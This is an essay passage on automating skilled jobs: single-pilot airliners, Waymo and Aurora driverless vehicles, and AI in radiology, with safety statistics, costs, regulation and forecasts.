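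If airlines tested single-pilot flying on 200 long-haul aircraft, each making two flights a day, they would complete 146,000 flights a year and take about 205 years to reach the roughly 30 million flights needed. The world's airlines together make about 40 million flights a year and could finish in nine months, but no regulator would let all of them fly with one pilot to find out whether it was safe.

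The 1981 task force had the easier question of whether two-person crews were as safe as three-person crews, and two-person jets had already made 19 million departures. Even if none of those flights had ended in a fatal accident, the rule of three would have shown only that the fatal accident rate was below about one in 6 million departures. Nobody has a comparable record for airliners with one pilot, and flying with two has become much safer since 1981, so single-pilot flying has to meet a higher standard with less evidence.

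Engineers can reduce the burden by testing parts of the system separately. Rutten and colleagues put the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation at around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65, presumably per flight hour. Over two and a half hours alone, that is 2.5 in a million. To keep the resulting crashes below one in 10 million flights, the backup could fail in at most

(1 ÷ 10,000,000) ÷ (2.5 ÷ 1,000,000) = 4 percent of cases

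By the rule of three, 75 realistic trials without a failure would show this. But the calculation allows one kind of emergency to cause all the permitted accidents, and engineers can test only emergencies they have thought of. For failures like the one over Iowa, there is no good substitute for a very large number of real flights.

### Aircraft under other rules

Garmin's Autoland, a system for light aircraft, can choose an airport, fly there, announce itself over the radio, land and stop with no help from a pilot. The FAA approved the first aircraft with it in 2020, and more than 1,700 now have it, according to King Air Magazine. It was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver, according to Thurber (2025), *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*. The aircraft had lost cabin pressure. Its two pilots were conscious,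 put on oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on, according to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*.

One success is very weak evidence of how often Autoland would fail, but Autoland can be useful without matching an airliner's safety record. If the only pilot passes out and no passenger can fly, the aircraft will almost certainly crash, so a system that worked nine times out of ten would save most of these flights. An airline that used the same system to replace a healthy second pilot would add a new risk to every flight.

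In 2001 an American Global Hawk, a large military drone, flew from California to Australia, taking off and landing automatically while people on the ground supervised. Armed forces have accepted far more crashes from large drones than an airline could, since a drone crash kills nobody on board.

Small cargo aircraft lie between the two. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft widely used for freight, in a short demonstration with nobody on board and a pilot supervising remotely. The economic case for automating these aircraft is fairly strong, because the pilot's pay is spread over only a ton or so of freight.

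The FAA has recently become stricter even about small jets. Effective September 29, 2026, it withdrew exemptions that had let some pilots fly alone in Cessna Citation business jets certified for two-pilot crews (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*).

### What a second pilot costs

Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot costs an airline $300 an hour including benefits. On a flight with 150 passengers, the second pilot costs each passenger $2 an hour. If the whole flight costs $9,000 an hour, removing that pilot would save about 3 percent. On a nine-seat aircraft, the same pilot would cost each passenger $33 an hour.

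For a large airline with 300 aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each, a three percent saving comes to $360 million a year. So airlines have much less to gain than trucking companies but much more than freight railroads, which would save about $12 a load by removing the last person from the cab. A single accident that the public blamed on the missing pilot could cost an airline many years of these savings.

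Single-pilot cruise would save less, because both pilots would still be on board. The savings would come from carrying fewer relief pilots on long flights. Rutten and colleagues did not expect even those savings unless regulators changed the limits on pilots' working hours, and they saw no sign that regulators planned to.

### What has happened since the study

Even before the study came out, EASA had moved its target for a decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030, Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. It now plans to develop better cockpit technology for two-pilot crews first and use that experience to judge whether anything more is possible. In September 2026 it was working on requirements for AI in particular areas of aviation, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Airbus had promoted single-pilot cruise as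 a better way to balance work and rest, but its Dragonfly automation project may remain at the research stage for some years, Dubois reported in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*.

The pilots' unions have kept up their campaign. ALPA (2025) announced that a bipartisan coalition had sent the FAA a letter in July 2025 asking it to oppose the European concept at the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets global standards. In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined on behalf of cabin crew, ground staff and air traffic controllers. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, Ambrosi called leaving one pilot alone at the controls "a dangerous idea."

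ALPA has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, and it was wrong about the DC-9-80. But its main arguments this time, about illness and cross-checking, match the findings of researchers who had no such interest.

### Why two pilots remain

By the 1970s, United flew its 737s with a flight engineer as a third crew member because of a labor dispute. The FAA had certified the aircraft for a crew of two, other airlines flew it with two, and the accident record showed no clear benefit from a third. United's use of flight engineers was therefore not a sign that the technology wasn't ready.

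The law requires a second pilot whether or not the technology is ready, so that pilot's presence has a likelihood ratio of about 1, as a freight conductor's does. The European study is better evidence. If a single pilot with current technology could not match two, the study would almost certainly have reached the result it did. If a single pilot could, there was still perhaps a 50 percent chance of that result, because the researchers lacked details of the newest systems. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2, which raises a 50 percent belief that the technology is not ready to 67 percent.

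The case for keeping at least one pilot is stronger, because an airliner with no pilot on board would have to handle every failure its designers had not foreseen, with hundreds of lives at stake. Cost matters less than on a freight train. Union opposition would probably delay a change even if the technology were ready, but even without that opposition, regulators would have no proof that the aircraft was safe enough.

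## Driverless cars and trucks

In October 2020 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, opened a taxi service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. At the time, most American metro trains had an operator, freight trains on American main lines had engineers, and every airliner had two pilots. An article in FreightWaves, a freight news site, had ranked fully autonomous trains and planes as easier than fully autonomous cars, noting that cruise missiles had flown themselves for decades. The ranking may well be right about the software, but driverless taxis became available to the public before pilotless airliners.

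### Two forecasts drawn from trains

In spring 2015 the columnist Justin Fox asked Lance Fritz, chief executive of the freight railroad Union Pacific, about driverless trains. Fritz said the company was not trying to develop them. Fox concluded that driverless cars would come first, in a column that Newsday ran as *Cars will drive themselves before freight trains do*. Many people would instead have taken Fritz's answer as bad news for driverless cars.

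One of Fox's reasons was that driverless cars would free billions of hours a year for people who now drive themselves, while there are few train engineers. Another was that Union Pacific owns its tracks as well as its trains, so it can look for the cheapest way to make the whole system safer. It had spent $1.7 billion on positive train control and expected to spend $800 million more. Fritz thought the same money would save more lives at level crossings. The railroad was also buying 480-foot rails instead of 80-foot ones, which would leave it with a sixth as many welds, where track most often fails. A company developing driverless cars can't rebuild the roads, so it has to put its money into the car.

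Fox was right about the order in the United States, where driverless taxis arrived in 2020 and main-line freight trains still have crews. Worldwide, Fox had the order wrong by about two years, because Rio Tinto's driverless ore trains entered service in 2018. Fox also warned that the change to driverless cars might take decades and could disappoint.

Dunietz forecast in Undark in 2018 that the pressures on trains might keep road vehicles from ever being fully autonomous. Dunietz also predicted that driverless vehicles would call on people for help in difficult situations, and that fleets would need staff to deal with riders and the police.

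### What companies and officials promised

Car and technology companies were making the opposite mistake.

| Company | Year | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2012 | Ordinary people would ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo's public service opened after eight |
| Tesla | 2016 | A car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
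| Ford | 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals would carry ride-hailing passengers in 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors | 2017 | Driverless taxis would run in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 |

In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's driverless car project, told an audience that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driver's license in four and a half years, and that the team meant to make sure the boy would not need one. Urmson now runs Aurora, the driverless truck company.

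In December 2016 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. It counted about 1.7 million heavy truck drivers and assumed that automation would eventually affect at least 80 percent of them. The council gave no date, but many people read the figure as a warning about the next few years. By 2023 the United States had about 2 million heavy truck drivers, roughly a fifth more than the council's count.

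Consultants were optimistic too. In 2016, Oliver Wyman's *A Driverless Future for Freight?* predicted that driverless cars would revolutionize personal transport within a decade and that trucks and trains might not be far behind. A decade later, few Americans have changed how they travel because of driverless cars.

Someone who doubted Ford's date in 2016 because trains still had drivers would therefore have been right to doubt it. The reasoning was poor, since most of those drivers were there because of contracts and costs, but promises at the time were so inflated that almost any reason for doubt led to a better forecast.

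The doubters then overstated their case. Waymo had been giving the public driverless rides for two years when Argo AI closed in October 2022. Five days later, in SupplyChainBrain's *What Now for Self-Driving Trucks?* (2022), a contributor still took it as settled that self-driving cars were "not going to happen" and expected no self-driving trucks any time soon.

### What was missing until about 2020

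A driverless car repeats a cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, detect what is around the car. Software identifies each object, predicts where it will go, chooses a path, and steers and brakes. By the mid-2010s several companies had cars that could do this on an ordinary street in normal conditions. That was enough for a convincing demonstration, which partly explains the promises.

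Most of the remaining difficulty was in rare events, such as a couch on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation and a car meets each kind once in a million miles on average. It will meet one of them every 1,000 miles, or about once a month for a typical driver. After a million miles of testing, the probability that a particular kind has not come up is e⁻¹, or 37 percent, so engineers would not have seen about 370 of them. After ten million miles they would have seen practically all of them. But if each kind came up only once in 100 million miles, they would still not have seen about 900 after ten million miles. By early 2020 Waymo had driven some 20 million miles on public roads, nearly all with a person at the wheel. Engineers can also test cars in simulation, but only on situations they think of.

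The software also has to predict what other people will do, which a metro train's software rarely needs to do. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not work out in time that she was crossing into the car's path. The employee in the driver's seat, who was supposed to intervene, was looking away.

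Companies also lacked proof of safety. American drivers have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a company needs

3 ÷ (1.1 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 270 million miles

without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its cars do better. Injuries are much more common. On the city streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough. Waymo passed a million miles with nobody at the wheel only in early 2023.

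By 2018, Arizona already allowed driverless cars, and Waymo was eager to remove the driver because its business depended on doing so. A person in the driver's seat of a test car that year was therefore good evidence of a technical limit.

### Starsky and Cruise

Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, tried to simplify the problem by narrowing the operating domain, meaning the roads, places, weather and speeds an automated vehicle is designed for. Its software drove trucks only on highways, and a remote driver took over at each end of the trip. In June 2019 it sent a truck with nobody on board about nine miles along a Florida highway, in traffic. The company closed in early 2020.

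Starsky's co-founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote afterward that each improvement in the software cost far more than the one before, and that investors would pay for new features but not for safety work they couldn't see. A founder has reasons to blame the technology and the investors, and Starsky was also running an ordinary trucking business, where profits are thin. But his claim about the rising cost of improvements fits what Li and colleagues found about computer vision. The Florida run showed that a truck could drive nine miles, which is far less than regular service requires.

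Cruise got much further. It was running driverless taxis in San Francisco when, on October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the taxis in December 2024.

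A regulator took Cruise off the road after a software mistake in a situation that engineers had probably never tested. Waymo kept operating in the same city under the same rules. According to a 2026 California State Assembly analysis, 36 companies had permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Six could test without a driver, and only Waymo had a permit to run a driverless service. If the law were the main obstacle, it would hold back all the companies about equally. Differences in technology and money better explain why Waymo got so far ahead.

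### Waymo's safety record

Waymo gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which suggested that it could reach a million by early 2026 if it kept growing at that rate. In November 2026 it gave more than half a million a week, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Growth had slowed from 25-fold in two years to about twofold in a year and a half.

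Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no driver. The expected numbers below, calculated from Waymo's figures, are the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
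| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

Three serious crashes is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If Waymo's true average for this distance were more than about nine, the probability of three or fewer would be below 2.5 percent. Even nine would be only 15 percent of the human figure.

The comparison depends on two adjustments by Waymo's researchers. Because people don't report many minor crashes to the police, they raised the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 percent that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's advantage falls from 82 percent to 74 percent. The researchers also weighted the human figures toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles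 at MIT, told Sataua that the software keeps changing, so data from earlier miles may not apply to the current car. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Waymo does not control, reached a similar but smaller figure. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). They did worse than human drivers in Austin, where Waymo had just begun to operate. Waymo's own figures through June 2026 show 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than for human drivers, but the two studies count different kinds of crash, so the change may not all be improvement.

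Driverless taxis are therefore technically feasible on mapped city streets, where they drive better than people do. But Waymo's total mileage grew by only about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, a rate of 200 million a year, while Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Only about one mile in 16,000 is a Waymo mile, so seeing a human driver on a random American road is almost no evidence about whether a car can drive itself.

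### Why Waymo left the freeways

According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025 and later extended the service to five of its 13 operating areas. On November 11, 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101 and another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere.

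It was the second stop of the year. Similar incidents in May had led to a pause and then a recall, described in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July, but the cars kept driving into closed lanes. In November Waymo issued another recall, covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company listed eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Nobody was hurt. Waymo gave nearly three million rides in those 40 days, so there were about four incidents per million rides, though only some rides used a freeway.

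The California ban is a legal limit, but the reason for it is technical. Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the ban doesn't apply. It has a strong incentive to offer those rides, because a trip across Phoenix is much slower without them, but it had no fix for the fault at the end of November. The absence of driverless freeway rides is therefore strong evidence that Waymo can't yet provide them to the required standard. Some of its caution may be about its reputation, since it also needs regulators' goodwill for its city service.

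Freeways are in some ways harder for driverless cars than downtown San Francisco, though most people would guess the opposite because freeways have no pedestrians or traffic lights and everyone goes the same way. A car that can't handle a situation in the city can usually slow down and stop, but a car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit at 65 miles an hour. Construction crews also change the lanes overnight, so the car's map is wrong where people are standing in the road.

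Waymo has also had trouble with unusual instructions on city streets. A second recall in November followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's hand signal and then lost sight of the officer. Waymo had already updated the software. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) also described a federal inquiry into cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after an update that should have prevented it. Federal investigators were also looking into a January crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. These are technical limits, but they have not made the cars more dangerous overall than human drivers.

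Other limits are purely legal. Until November 21, 2025, Waymo's California permit covered little more than the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo needed separate approval from the state's utilities commission for San Diego. New York City let Waymo test in 2025 only with a trained specialist at the wheel. An Oakland resident who saw no driverless taxis in early 2025 could not infer anything about the software from that, because the same cars were carrying passengers across the bay.

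### Why trucks came later than taxis

If cost had decided the order, long-distance trucks should have been automated before taxis, because a truck uses more than a hundred times as much driving labor per load as a freight train and spends most of its time on highways. Paxton (2026) observed in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that the job looks straightforward to automate, yet driverless trucks had seemed about to take off for years. Many driverless-truck start-ups failed in the early 2020s, and Waymo dropped its truck project in 2023 to concentrate on taxis.

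The physics is one reason. The energy of a moving vehicle grows with its weight and with the square of its speed. A truck loaded to 80,000 pounds weighs 16 times as much as a 5,000-pound car, and 65 miles an hour is 2.6 times as fast as 25, so the truck has about

16 × 2.6² ≈ 108

times the energy of the car on a city street. It needs far more distance to stop, its sensors must see much farther ahead, and a mistake is more likely to kill someone.

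Texas has let companies run vehicles with no human driver since 2017, and its highways carry a great deal of freight, but no company began regular driverless freight service on them until 2025. If a working driverless truck, legal and offering large savings, would have had only a 20 percent chance of going unused there through 2024, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. That raises a 50 percent belief that the technology was not ready to 83 percent. The argument from missing automation worked well here because the usual reasons for not using a working technology were mostly absent.

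### Aurora and the observer in the cab

Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. Within weeks someone was back in the driver's seat. PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for an observer because the trucks contained prototype parts. Aurora maintained that its system was safe without the observer, who was there only to watch.

The observer is harder to interpret than a flight engineer on United's 737s. PACCAR knew its own truck, and doubt about prototype parts is a technical concern, though about the vehicle rather than the software driving it. PACCAR also had its name on the truck and could expect lawsuits after a crash. Aurora had already run the route with no one in the driver's seat, so the observer's return was weak evidence about the software, but most people who saw an observer at the wheel could not have known this.

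Aurora counted these trips as driverless. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that the company had five trucks in October 2025 and had added a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Its driverless miles passed 100,000 that month, 250,000 by January 2026 and 440,000 by June. Nearly all of those miles fail the test of whether a machine has replaced the person on the spot, because the observer was still in the cab. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) announced a new fleet of trucks from another manufacturer, International, that would run without the observer. The fleet launched in July.

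Aurora expected to finish 2026 with more than 200 driverless trucks, according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). FleetOwner reported in *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) that Roush, the engineering company that fits out the trucks, was aiming for a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026. Driverless-vehicle companies have often missed targets like these.

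Aurora is also much further than Waymo from proving its safety on the road. Large American trucks are involved in about 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, Aurora would need to drive about 180 million miles without one to show that its trucks are at least as safe. It had driven less than half a million. A thousand trucks that each drove 100,000 miles a year would take nearly two years to drive 180 million miles.

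### Rules for trucks

California banned driverless vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds until April 28, 2026, so the absence of driverless trucks on its roads before then was not evidence about whether the technology worked. The ban kept the driverless truck companies Aurora and Kodiak from testing there, even though Kodiak's office is in Mountain View, California.

California's new rules still require a company to test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one, then submit a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Cars need only 50,000 miles at each stage. Five trucks each driving 100,000 miles a year would take two years to finish both stages, unless the state accepted miles driven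 elsewhere. Aurora and Kodiak received the first permits in August 2026, with a safety driver in every truck.

The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, has fought driverless trucks for years. The California legislature passed union-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in every heavy automated truck, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. On August 5, 2026, Teamsters California asked a court to repeal the new rules. The union argued that the DMV had not properly studied the economic effects or weighed the risks to other road users, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026), but the suit does not claim that the trucks can't drive.

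A smaller problem was a federal rule that requires a truck driver who stops on the shoulder to put out warning triangles or flares within ten minutes, which a truck with nobody on board can't do. Aurora and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The regulator refused in December 2024, then gave Aurora a temporary waiver in October 2025. The rule didn't stop Aurora from starting driverless runs before it had the waiver. The rule would matter more with thousands of trucks, because a company would need people near every mile of road to put out the warnings.

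### What a driverless mile costs

American trucking companies spend roughly $1 a mile on a driver's pay and benefits. Starting in 2027, Aurora plans to let customers buy their own trucks and subscribe to its driving system for more than $0.85 a mile, according to CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese-language report on Aurora's second-quarter results. Aurora aims to charge over $2 a mile where it runs the trucks itself.

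At $0.85 a mile, the subscription would save a carrier at most $0.15 a mile in wages. In the earlier comparison with rail, driving labor for a 2,750-mile trip across the country cost about $2,500. The subscription for that trip would cost at least $2,340. Unless a competitor forces the price down, most of the saving would go to Aurora.

The carrier would gain more from the truck's time. American rules require drivers to take ten hours off after 11 hours of driving. On the 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix, at an average of 60 miles an hour, a lone driver needs about 27 hours including the rest. A driverless truck needs about 17, plus stops for fuel, so it can start its next load hours earlier. That helps explain why Hirschbach Motor Lines, a trucking company, signed a preliminary agreement to run 500 Aurora trucks in 2027 and 2028.

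Aurora, however, lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million. Most of its costs are now for development, and it expects its new hardware to cost less than half as much as the old. It still has to spread those costs over far more trucks, so cost remains an obstacle in Texas even though getting permission is not.

### How Dunietz's forecast turned out

Dunietz was right about several details. Taxis, where Dunietz saw some of the largest savings, were the first road vehicles to go driverless. Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they get stuck, so Reimer objects to calling them autonomous. Liability probably helped put the observer back in Aurora's cab, and political opposition to driverless trucks was strongest where the Teamsters were. If "fully autonomous" means that nobody ever helps, Dunietz's main forecast still holds.

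If the forecast was about vehicles with nobody in them, it failed within two years for taxis and now looks likely to fail for trucks too. The pressures Dunietz described were real, but they differed from state to state. Waymo could start in Arizona and Aurora in Texas while New York and California were still deciding. An American railroad can't start in the most willing states in the same way, because the federal crew rule covers the whole country and its union contracts apply across state lines.

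## Radiologists and software that reads scans

A radiologist is a doctor who interprets X-rays, CT scans and other medical images and reports the findings to the doctor who ordered them. Software for this job doesn't have to control physical equipment, because the images are already digital files and the report is text. Radiology therefore looked like one of the easiest skilled professions to automate. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists.

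### What Hinton forecast

Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists because it would get far more experience. According to MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near*, he added that "it might be ten years" and that there were already plenty of radiologists.

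The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that software would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the advice also depended on hospitals, insurers and patients, which he knew much less about.

Following the advice would have been harmful. Radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if American programs had stopped taking trainees in 2017, no classes would have finished training from 2022 to 2026. At roughly 1,200 people a class, that is 6,000 radiologists, about one in six of those now practicing.

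Hinton has since taken back part of the forecast. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, as reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*. In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he explained the mistake by saying that doctors order more scans when reading them gets cheaper, and that he had based his picture of the job on a former student who didn't much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted images. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

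In the interview, Hinton remembered predicting that radiologists would have stopped reading scans after about five years, which is a forecast about adoption. His 2016 sentence was about the software's ability, so it could come true even if radiologists still read every scan.

### Training places, pay and vacancies

American programs offered 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025 and 1,239 in 2026, and filled 98 percent of them both years, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Interventional radiologists, who use imaging to guide procedures such as opening a blocked artery, train separately. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reported that programs in the two fields together offered a record 1,478 places in 2026, up 5 percent, though fewer people applied. Hinton's forecast may have had a small effect on applications. A radiology resident wrote in The New Republic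 in 2024 that it had put some people off the field.

Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, the third-highest of any specialty in a survey covered by AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Works in Progress, 2025) reports that an earlier average of $520,000 was 48 percent above the 2015 level. Prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the increase after inflation was about a tenth.

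Employers take a median of 188 days to fill a radiologist's post, and a federal agency projects a shortage of 2,450 radiologists in 2027, about 6 percent of the profession. Both figures appear in *Navigating the Radiologist Shortage* by Medicus Healthcare Solutions, a staffing firm that benefits from shortages. Some of the most striking vacancy figures are for technologists, who operate the scanners, rather than for radiologists. These include the near-record rates that Allegretto reported in 2025 in *ASRT survey shows vacancy rates still high among imaging departments* and the shortfall of 600 people in the San Francisco Bay Area that Jones (2026) described in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*.

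Much of the shortage has nothing to do with AI. The number of practicing radiologists grew 12 percent between 2010 and 2022, to 38,306, barely keeping up with the population, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*. The American College of Radiology (ACR) found that the share leaving the profession each year rose from 1.1 to 2.5 percent over a similar period. Older Americans also need more scans.

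### One finding on one kind of scan

In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists and took less than a second per image. By 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*.

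Most of these products detect one finding on one kind of scan, such as bleeding on a head CT. To cover more, a hospital buys dozens of models and runs them through a shared platform, which returns a list of separate answers. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read.

Adding more narrow models also adds false alarms. Suppose a hospital runs 50 models on the scan of a healthy person, and each one correctly reports "nothing here" 95 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all 50 are right is

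0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8 percent

so 92 percent of healthy patients would get at least one false alarm. Even if each model were right 99 percent of the time, about 39 percent would. Someone has to go through these alarms and decide which ones matter, so a hospital can own 50 models that each beat a radiologist at one task and still need the radiologist.

Radiologists also do a lot besides reading scans. In a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, interpreting images took 36 percent of their time. They spent the rest supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking whether doctors had ordered the right scan. The study is old and covered only hospital staff. Many radiologists, like Hinton's former student, now work from home and do little except read scans.

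Even so, reading is valuable enough to attract investment. If 36 percent of the average radiologist's pay is for reading, then across 38,306 radiologists it comes to

0.36 × $571,000 × 38,306 ≈ $7.9 billion a year

A company that automated even part of radiologists' work could make a lot of money, whereas railroads would save very little per load by removing the engineer. So small savings do not explain why radiologists still read scans.

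### Accuracy outside the test hospital

Developers usually test a model on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data. Of the models with a reported number of test sites in 2024, 38 percent had test data from only one hospital. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from other hospitals, according to Mousa. Other hospitals use different scanners and settings, and see different patients. Developers also tend to leave blurred images and doubtful diagnoses out of the training data, so the models train least on the cases where doctors most need help. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labeled surgical staples as bleeding.

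In 1998 the FDA approved an earlier generation of software, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. Trials had suggested that radiologists found more cancers with it. In 2001 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, began paying about $7 extra per mammogram when radiologists used the software, and by 2010 they used it on about 74 percent of American mammograms.

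Software for reading mammograms did not work in ordinary practice. A study of 430,000 mammograms covered 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. Those seven did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who had the software's prompts found about half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without it found 68 percent. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, probably because doctors were reassured when they saw no mark. Medicare stopped paying extra for use of the software in 2018.

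The formula for weighing an unused machine as evidence included a small allowance for companies that adopt machines that fail. Software that reads mammograms was a very large example of this. In 2010, someone who judged the software by how widely it was used would have wrongly concluded that computers were good at reading mammograms.

### General models on hard cases

Since 2025 researchers have also tested general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ordinary chatbots, on radiology. These can process any kind of image, so there is no need for a separate product for each finding.

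*Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested radiologists, trainees and AI models on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists diagnosed 83 percent correctly, trainees 45 percent, and the best model, GPT-5, 30 percent. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 51 to 57 percent on the same cases, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

In 2026 the same group, at Ashoka University in India, released a harder version with 200 cases. Models and doctors had to give a confidence level with each answer, and could answer "I don't know." A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong answer lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored about 989 out of 2,000, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists, according to The Decoder's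 *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

The scoring explains how a model can nearly match radiologists on accuracy but not on points. With 2,000 points for 200 cases, each case is worth up to 10. Take a model that gets 120 cases right and 80 wrong and is fully confident every time:

120 × 10 − 80 × 10 = 400 points

If it answered "I don't know" on the 80 cases it got wrong, it would score 1,200 with the same number of correct diagnoses. Many of the models answered nearly every case and lost points this way.

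A hospital can safely let software handle some scans alone only if the software reliably passes the others to a doctor. If the software's confidence doesn't indicate when it is likely to be wrong, a radiologist has to check every scan, and the hospital saves much less time.

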